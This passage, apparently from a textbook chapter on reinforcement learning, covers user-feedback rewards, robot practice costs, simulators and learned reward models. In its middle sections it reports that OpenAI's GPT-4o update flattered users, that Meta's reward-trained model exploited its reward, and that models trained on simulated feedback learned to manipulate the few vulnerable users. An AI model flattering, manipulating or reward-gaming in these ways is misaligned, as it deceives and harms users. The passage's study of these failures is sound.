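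*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' forecasts of success, made before, during and after tasks, with the results. The agents were overconfident at every stage, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77% on average. That gap of 0.55 implies a mean squared error of at least 0.30, whereas always forecasting 22% would give only 0.17. Forecasts made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

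*Blind Spots* (2026) ran a similar test on two sets of terminal tasks. Each model gave its forecast from the task description alone, before taking any action. The gap between average forecast and actual success, in percentage points, was:

| Model | First set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but their success rates fell by more. Errors like these would make an agent attempt tasks it should hand over, just as the over-optimistic critic made the robot attempt a task when it could have passed the bowl to a person.

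A critic trained on a model's results can forecast that model's success much more accurately than a model with greater general ability. Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to forecast whether the smaller model would solve each problem, and told it that model's average success rate. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their much smaller critic after training on the model's results.

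### Services that learn from their users

An online service has no automatic check for whether a person found a suggestion useful, so it learns from what people do. Cursor, the company behind a code editor of the same name, described one such system in *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025). The editor suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

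0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor trains it directly on these rewards, without a separate filter to suppress suggestions. The method needs data from the current policy, so the company releases a new version, collects user responses, and trains again. Cursor reported that one round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures imply about the same number of accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) with fewer interruptions. They come from Cursor itself, and its report doesn't include a comparison of predicted and actual acceptance.

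Acceptance arrives within seconds, but the outcome that matters may take much longer. A programmer might accept a change and delete it the next day. In *Impatient Bandits* (2023), a peer-reviewed study of podcast recommendations at Spotify, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues wanted to find shows that people would keep returning to over two months. Waiting two months for each reward makes learning slow, while early clicks are a poor guide to lasting interest. They trained a model on past shows to predict the two-month result from the results so far, and updated the prediction over time. A bandit algorithm that, unlike a contextual bandit, ignores the user's situation then used these predictions to choose what to recommend. This approach did substantially better than waiting for the full result or learning from early signals alone.

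Treating a reward that has not arrived yet as a zero would bias the estimates. If 30% of listeners eventually return but only 5% do so on the first day, a system that counts everyone else as a failure will start with an estimate of 0.05. New shows would look worse than old ones because their listeners have had less time to return.

Many users never respond. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people like an answer and 5% of them press thumbs-up, while 2.5% of the other 400 press thumbs-down. The service receives 30 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, which suggests 75% approval when the true figure is 60%. Collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't correct this error. A service also gets no response to suggestions it didn't show, so it can keep undervaluing them, as in the hot stove effect.

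The mix of users also changes. If 70 of 100 users are satisfied and half of the other 30 leave, the satisfaction rate rises from 70% to about 82% without any improvement in the service. Comparing two randomly chosen groups over the same period, and counting the people who leave, avoids mistaking these departures for an improvement.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes that had each looked helpful alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been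 limiting flattery, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The update had done well in OpenAI's usual automated evaluations, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. The company gave more weight to the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

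A reward model that predicts approval perfectly can still lead a language model to flatter users. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the reward model correctly predicts that a flattering answer would get a thumbs-up 90% of the time and an honest one 60%. The main reward gives the flattering answer 0.3 and the honest one 0.8. If approval makes up half of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. If approval makes up 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. Changing the weights reverses the result even though the predictions are equally accurate. OpenAI didn't publish figures for how well its signal predicted ratings, so its case doesn't prove that the predictions were accurate. It does show that users can like a model in a trial and the developer may still have to withdraw it.

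In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether users would respond to an answer with a "Love" reaction. The model reliably predicted later reactions, and training a language model on its predictions raised the number of Love reactions by 28% in a live trial. This training also led the language model to exploit the reward, so the researchers had to balance the reward against scores for helpfulness and safety.

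An average can also hide harm to a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

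## What real reward costs and what simulated reward misses

The manipulation experiments used simulated users, who cost little and can't be harmed. Real reward takes time, equipment and people to collect, and some of it is wrong. A developer can replace part of it with simulated reward, but a policy trained that way may learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) listed obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators, including scarce data, delays in sensors and motors, safety limits and changing environments. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) defined a set of such challenges mathematically in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* and measured how each one affected leading algorithms on simulated control tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey from Shanghai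 AI Laboratory, still has sections on the gap between simulation and reality, irreversible actions and hardware drift.

### The cost of one success rate

Suppose a robot succeeds 70% of the time and an engineer wants to estimate that rate from n test attempts. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimate's random error, is √(0.7 × 0.3/n). Getting it down to 2 percentage points takes

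n = 0.21/0.02² = 525 attempts

At four minutes per attempt, the 525 attempts needed to estimate one fixed policy's expected reward with a standard error of 2 points take 35 robot-hours. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 2,100 attempts, or 140 hours. Measuring the difference between two such policies with a standard error of 2 points also takes 140 hours, because both estimates have errors and each policy needs 1,050 attempts. A simulator running 525 copies of the task in parallel at normal speed would finish the first test in four minutes.

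In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured such costs on a small 3D-printed arm that moved a cube from a table to a tray and back, so each task prepared the other. Under one rule, the arm kept trying as long as it could reach the cube. Under the second, it also asked a person for help after two failures in a row. In 51 minutes of robot time, the arm succeeded in 79% of 47 attempts under the first rule and 66% of 32 under the second. If the rules were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. Detecting a real gap of that size with 80% reliability would take about 180 attempts per rule.

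Counting attempts also leaves out the time the robot spent returning to its starting pose and checking where the cube was, which was about a quarter of the total. Each success took 50 seconds of robot time under the first rule and 57 under the second.

### Late, rare and mistaken rewards

The final reward comes minutes after most of the movements that led to it, and sensors add a shorter delay. If a camera image is 0.2 seconds old and the robot sends 30 commands per second, the image shows the situation six commands ago. Two identical images can then have different values, depending on the commands sent since they were taken. The agent can distinguish these cases if its input includes its recent commands.

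Reward can also be too rare to learn from. If a policy succeeds in 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts, or nearly seven hours of practice, will produce no successes.

When a reward does arrive, it may be wrong. Telrandhe and Sharma had to correct their camera-based success detector three times. A cube resting in the tray could appear to be outside it, a cube in mid-air could appear to be inside it, and the arm hid the tray at the moment of release. Suppose a detector misses 5% of successes and counts 10% of failures as successes. The recorded success rate is then

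0.95p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85p

where p is the true rate. The side grasp, which succeeds 60% of the time, scores 0.61, and the grasp from above, which succeeds 20% of the time, scores 0.27. Both numbers are wrong, but the better grasp still comes first, and an engineer who knew the detector's error rates could recover the true values.

The ranking can change if the detector's errors depend on the action. Suppose the arm blocks the camera during grasps from above, so the detector records 60% of failed grasps from above as successes. The recorded success rate for that grasp is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.67. The agent would switch to the worse grasp, and further practice with the same detector would reinforce that choice.

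### Resets, wear and danger

After most attempts, a person or a machine has to put the objects back. If the bowl rolls out of reach and nobody notices, every later attempt fails. With a step size of 0.1, 20 such failures would lower an estimated value of 0.7 to about 0.09, even though the grasp is as good as before. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robots that practise with few resets, compared several reset methods with a budget of 1,000 resets each. Only the methods that forced a reset of every unrecoverable scene kept improving as they used more of their budget.

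Automatic resets save human time but can change what the robot's success rate means. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent resets the scene by calling programmed skills. For tasks that need careful contact, the agent can start the robot at the hardest part, such as inserting a pin, so the robot practices that part more. But if the robot inserts the pin 60% of the time from there and reaches that point in 80% of full attempts, it completes the whole task only 48% of the time.

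Starting positions mattered a great deal for Telrandhe and Sharma's arm. Its policy for putting the cube in the tray succeeded in all ten trials from hand-placed starts. When the arm practised alone and began each attempt where the last one had ended, the policy failed all five attempts. After the researchers added a return to the starting pose, it succeeded in 28 of 47 attempts.

They also proposed treating a request for help as an action with a price. A fresh start is worth requesting if

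(chance after a reset − chance now) × 50 seconds > λ × 8.8 seconds

Here 50 seconds is the robot time per success, 8.8 seconds is the human time a requested reset took, and λ is the value of a second of human time relative to a second of robot time. With λ = 1, help has to raise the chance of success by about 17 percentage points. When the researchers applied this rule to their records, they found that it would never have triggered a request for help, because attempts right after a failure had succeeded about as often as other attempts. They have not yet tested the rule on the arm.

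Practice also wears out the robot. The arm's joints turned a total of about 7,700 degrees per success, or 21 full turns. The researchers also had to refit a wrist part between sessions.

Showing that a policy is safe can take longer than measuring its success rate. If a policy breaks something once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts still has a 37% chance of passing without damage. Bringing that chance down to 5% would take about 3,000 attempts, or 200 robot-hours.

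### A world that changes and can't rewind

The 35-hour test relies on nothing changing while it runs. If wear steadily lowers the robot's success rate from 75% to 65% during the test, the 70% average is correct for the test as a whole, but by the end the robot succeeds only 65% of the time.

Comparing two actions also takes more trials on a real robot, because the robot can't replay the same moment with a different action. Suppose grasp A succeeds 60% of the time and grasp B 50%. If the engineer tests them in separate attempts, the difference between the two results in each pair has a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, and estimating the average difference with a standard error of 2 percentage points takes 1,225 pairs. A simulator can test both grasps from the same starting point. If A succeeds whenever B does, the results differ in 10% of cases, the variance falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and 225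 pairs are enough.

### Physics simulators

A physics simulator uses settings such as mass and friction to calculate how objects move. A policy's transfer error is the difference between its value in the simulator and its value on the real robot. This error varies between policies, and training tends to select policies whose value the simulator overestimates. This resembles maximization bias, except that running the simulator for longer doesn't reduce the error.

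Suppose a robot can grasp a cup quickly or carefully, and its chance of success depends on friction:

| Friction | Fast grasp | Careful grasp |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.81 |

If the simulator always uses high friction, the agent learns the fast grasp. On a real cup with low friction, it succeeds 10% of the time, even though its critic correctly predicts a 95% success rate in the simulator.

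Randomized simulation draws new settings for each attempt, so the agent looks for a policy that works well on average. Here it would learn the careful grasp, which is a slightly worse choice if the real cup has high friction. The learned value of 0.81 is an average over many simulated cups, and the right value for the real one may be 0.78 or 0.85. Randomization can't correct a mistake that all the simulated cups share. If the simulator treats a soft cup as rigid, its predictions may be wrong at every level of friction.

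A simulator can also vary the starting situation with no extra effort. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes OmniReset, which generates four kinds of start, including some where the robot is moving towards the object and others where its gripper is near a suitable grasp point, either open or closed. The program discards starts in which objects overlap, runs the physics briefly to let the scene settle, and trains on a random mixture. According to Telrandhe and Sharma, the resulting policies worked on physical robots without further training and retried after failures. This is good evidence that simulated practice can teach a useful skill, but it doesn't show that the simulated values match real success rates.

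### Robot football on the field and in simulation

In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) used four learning methods to train policies separately on a physical robot and in a randomized simulator. The experiment therefore didn't measure transfer, but we can compare how the methods did in each setting.

The robot, a small humanoid called a NAO, had to dribble a ball into a goal using only its own sensors, and it often lost sight of the ball. Its reward included 10 points for a goal, judged from its own estimate of the ball's position, so it could be rewarded for a goal that never happened. The researchers therefore counted real goals separately. They also rewarded progress only while the robot had an up-to-date view of the ball.

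The most successful method kept a running prediction of the hidden situation and corrected the part about the ball only when the robot saw it. A second method had a more general memory, a third used only the current estimates, and a fourth imitated 50 demonstrations. Each method could take at most 7,000 training actions on hardware. The tests used five ball positions, two of them new, and allowed four minutes for each goal.

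| Method | Real goals during training | Real test goals out of 5 | Average success in simulation after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive memory | 9 | 5 | 79% |
| General memory | 4 | 4 | 64% |
| No memory | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 4% |

The real robot tests included real sensor noise and ball contact, which a simulator would simplify, but the sample was tiny. The hardware results appear to come from one training run per method, and a method with a true success rate of 55% would still score five goals out of five 5% of the time. The simulation results came from five training runs per method and 11,220 test attempts. At up to a minute each, those attempts could have taken a physical robot up to 187 hours, not counting resets.

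The results from both settings support the claim that memory helps, but they are less consistent on which kind of memory is better. In simulation, general memory was ahead after 10,000 steps, predictive memory led from 20,000 to 90,000, and the two were about equal at 100,000. The hardware runs stopped at 7,000 actions, and the simulation results give no reason to expect predictive memory to be ahead that early. Gao and colleagues note that the control frequency also differed between the two settings, so the step counts may not be comparable.

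### Learned reward models

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to predict how many seconds remain until a task is complete. The model learned from more than 7,000 hours of recordings of robots and people, and the timestamps supplied the correct answers.

The time remaining falls steadily in a recording of a successful task, so a model trained this way can take a shortcut and judge only how far through the recording each image comes. Huang and colleagues discouraged this by choosing images at irregular intervals and often shuffling them. On recordings from unfamiliar robots, the full model ranked attempts by quality with an average Kendall's τ of 0.70, compared with 0.16 without shuffling.

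To turn the predictions into rewards, they used

reward = 0.1 × (γΦ′ − Φ) − 1

where Φ is minus the predicted number of seconds remaining and Φ′ is the same quantity one step later. The −1 becomes 0 on the step that completes the task. Ignoring discounting, a movement that cuts the prediction from 20 seconds to 18 earns 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If the robot then drops the object and the prediction rises to 30, it receives −1.2 − 1 = −2.2. The robot can't collect bonuses by moving back and forth, because each loss cancels the earlier gain.

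The researchers tested the model on four tasks with a two-armed robot. None of the tasks, objects or scenes had appeared in the model's training data. The robot practised with one of three rewards, and the table shows its successes out of 20 tests per task. Sparse reward was −1 per step until the robot succeeded. Robometer is an earlier reward model.

| Reward | Bread into basket | Steak onto plate | Box into drawer | Moving a box with both arms | Average |
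|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue | 9 | 15 | 14 | 20 | 72.5% |
| Robometer | 7 | 9 | 13 | 13 | 52.5% |
| Sparse | 8 | 9 | 8 | 14 | 48.8% |

Starting positions varied in every task except the drawer task. Over 80 tests, the 24-point gap between RynnValue and sparse reward is too large to be luck in testing, though most of it came from the last three tasks. People reset the scene and judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and that real result stayed in the reward, so the experiment tested simulated reward only in combination with real results. On the last two tasks, all three versions started from a policy trained with Robometer's rewards.

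Relying on the model without that check was riskier. When Huang and colleagues used it to remove poor segments from demonstrations, the average success rate of a policy that imitated the rest rose from 35% to 42.5%, but its success rate with the drawer fell from 40% to 0%. They suspect that the model discarded useful movements because its camera images didn't show how firmly the gripper held the box or whether it lined up with the drawer.

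A policy trained on a reward model's output can exploit the same blind spot. The total bonus in an attempt depends mainly on the first and last predictions, so a robot could gain by ending in a position that only looks finished, such as holding the bread just above the basket. Using the model to choose between movements also risks maximization bias. Using RynnValue to choose among four candidates at each decision raised success on two tasks from 27 to 32 out of 40. The gain could be luck, but there is no sign of harm.

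### Generated experience

Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, used a learned model of the world to get more from each attempt by a physical robot:

1. The robot practises, with human corrections when necessary, and stores what happened.
2. The system takes a stretch of a real attempt and changes its movements slightly, scaling them by up to 20% and adding some noise.
3. A video model predicts what the cameras would have seen, and a reward model labels the result as a success or a failure.
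4. The critic and policy train on a mixture of real and generated steps, with at most 30% generated.
5. The real attempts also retrain the video model.

Attempts generated by a video model give a rough idea of what would have happened if the robot had moved differently, but they may be wrong. Suppose a peg goes into its hole in half of real attempts but in 90% of generated ones. A critic trained on 70% real and 30% generated results would estimate the chance of success as 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. Bootstrapping then spreads this overestimate to earlier situations. The policy will also favour the movements that the video model shows succeeding most often, whether or not they work.

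Xue and colleagues limited this in two ways. They balanced generated successes against failures to keep the critic's values close to those for real data. They also used less generated data while the policy's choices were still very random, because they expected errors to do more harm then.

The comparison used five tasks with 20 demonstrations each. Among the earlier methods, HIL-SERL used no generated data, and WMPO trained its policy only in the video model.

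| Task | HIL-SERL | WMPO | WorldSample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 84% | 90% | 95% |
| Insertion | 63% | 82% | 95% |
| Sorting | 66% | 72% | 95% |
| Pick and place | 55% | 78% | 84% |
| Assembly | 10% | 23% | 42% |
| Average | 56% | 69% | 82% |

WorldSample also cut the average number of training steps by 59%, from 56,000 to 23,000, but training time fell by only 23%, from 83 minutes to 64. The paper doesn't report the number of test attempts behind these success rates, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

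Tests on the insertion task suggest that the controls matter but don't show exactly how. Success fell from 95% to 61% when the researchers stopped adjusting the amount of generated data, and to 76% when they stopped balancing successes and failures. With neither control, success was 86%, higher than with either one alone, although training took more than three times as many steps. If each control only removed part of the error, dropping both should have lowered success the most. The controls may interact, or some of these differences may be due to chance.

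### Experience first or simulation first

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn mainly from their own continuing experience, with rewards from the environment. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent rewarded this way can't discover a strategy the expert undervalues. A person who has eaten a cake, by contrast, can report whether it tasted good, and that report measures a consequence. A health assistant could similarly learn from changes in heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

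They also argue that agents trained in simulators mastered games with precise rules and rewards but didn't go on to master open-ended problems, where many signals matter and none is exactly the goal. Their proposal still includes some simulation. The agent would learn a model of the world, plan with it, and keep correcting it as real outcomes arrive.

Even with real signals, someone still has to choose the right reward, as the use of approval ratings in the GPT-4o update showed. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that combines several signals according to the user's goal and changes if the user is dissatisfied. That makes it easier to fix a poor reward once a user complains, but it won't help with harm that the user doesn't notice.

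The chapter presents an argument rather than an experiment, and its main example has features of both real and simulated reward. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The checker's verdicts are real outcomes, because a formal proof is either valid or invalid, but they are also easy to obtain, exact and repeatable, which are the usual advantages of a simulator. Few rewards in kitchens or hospitals have all of these properties. In another example, a search for stronger materials, the reward comes from a materials simulator, so it counts as simulated reward in the sense used here.

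The strongest argument for starting in simulation is that most early attempts fail, and failures do the least harm there. A simulator can start an attempt from any situation, repeat it with a different action, and include accidents that nobody would cause on purpose with a real robot. The robot can then save its few hundred real attempts for learning where the simulator was wrong. OmniReset's transfer to physical robots supports starting in simulation. So do SayCan's success estimates, which came largely from a simulator and still improved planning in a mock kitchen.

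The evidence for learning from real experience is strongest where a policy already works fairly well. QT-Opt, π\*0.6 and Learning while Deploying all improved through practice, but they had first learned from large sets of recordings, so their results don't show that a robot should start with real practice alone.

WMPO beat HIL-SERL on average without practising on the robot, which seems to favour simulation, but the video model it trained in had already learned from real attempts. Its results also varied with the difficulty of the physics. WMPO came within 5 points of WorldSample at pushing but reached only half of WorldSample's success rate at the delicate assembly task.

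Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a simulator can represent what determines the reward. It often can when the reward depends on whether a bowl is on a plate, at least well enough to begin training. Simulating whether a person will still be glad of some advice six months later is much harder, so an agent may have to wait to find out.

### Correcting a simulator with real outcomes

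An engineer can use real attempts to improve the simulator. With a physics simulator, they repeat the recorded movements in simulation and adjust settings such as friction until the results match. With a learned model, they train it further on the attempts. Xue and colleagues measured how closely their video model's predictions matched real video. Demonstrations alone barely improved the predictions, whereas the robot's own attempts made the typical squared error per pixel roughly 65 times smaller. They attribute this to the greater variety of those attempts, which included failures and recoveries. But a peg that misses its hole by a millimetre changes very few pixels, so a small image error doesn't guarantee a correct reward.

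Real outcomes can also correct the simulator's estimate of a policy's value without changing the simulator:

corrected value = simulated average + average of (real result − simulated result)

The second average comes from pairs of real and simulated attempts with the same starting position. The doubly robust estimate uses the same idea, with a model in place of the simulator. Suppose the simulator gives a success rate of 75% over very many runs. In the paired attempts, 7.5% succeed only in simulation and 2.5% succeed only in reality. The correction is 0.025 − 0.075 = −0.05, so the corrected value is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70.

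The differences between paired results have a variance of about 0.0975, compared with 0.21 for real results alone. Reaching a standard error of 2 points therefore takes 244 real attempts instead of 525, or 16 robot-hours instead of 35. Pairing helps only if the simulator predicts which attempts will fail. If its results were unrelated to the real ones, the same method would need 994 real attempts, more than the 525 needed without the simulator.

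The engineer should hold out some real attempts from the correction to test it. The test also has to be repeated on new attempts as the policy improves, because training moves the policy towards behaviour that the corrected simulator still rewards too highly, and the earlier attempts may contain no examples of that behaviour.
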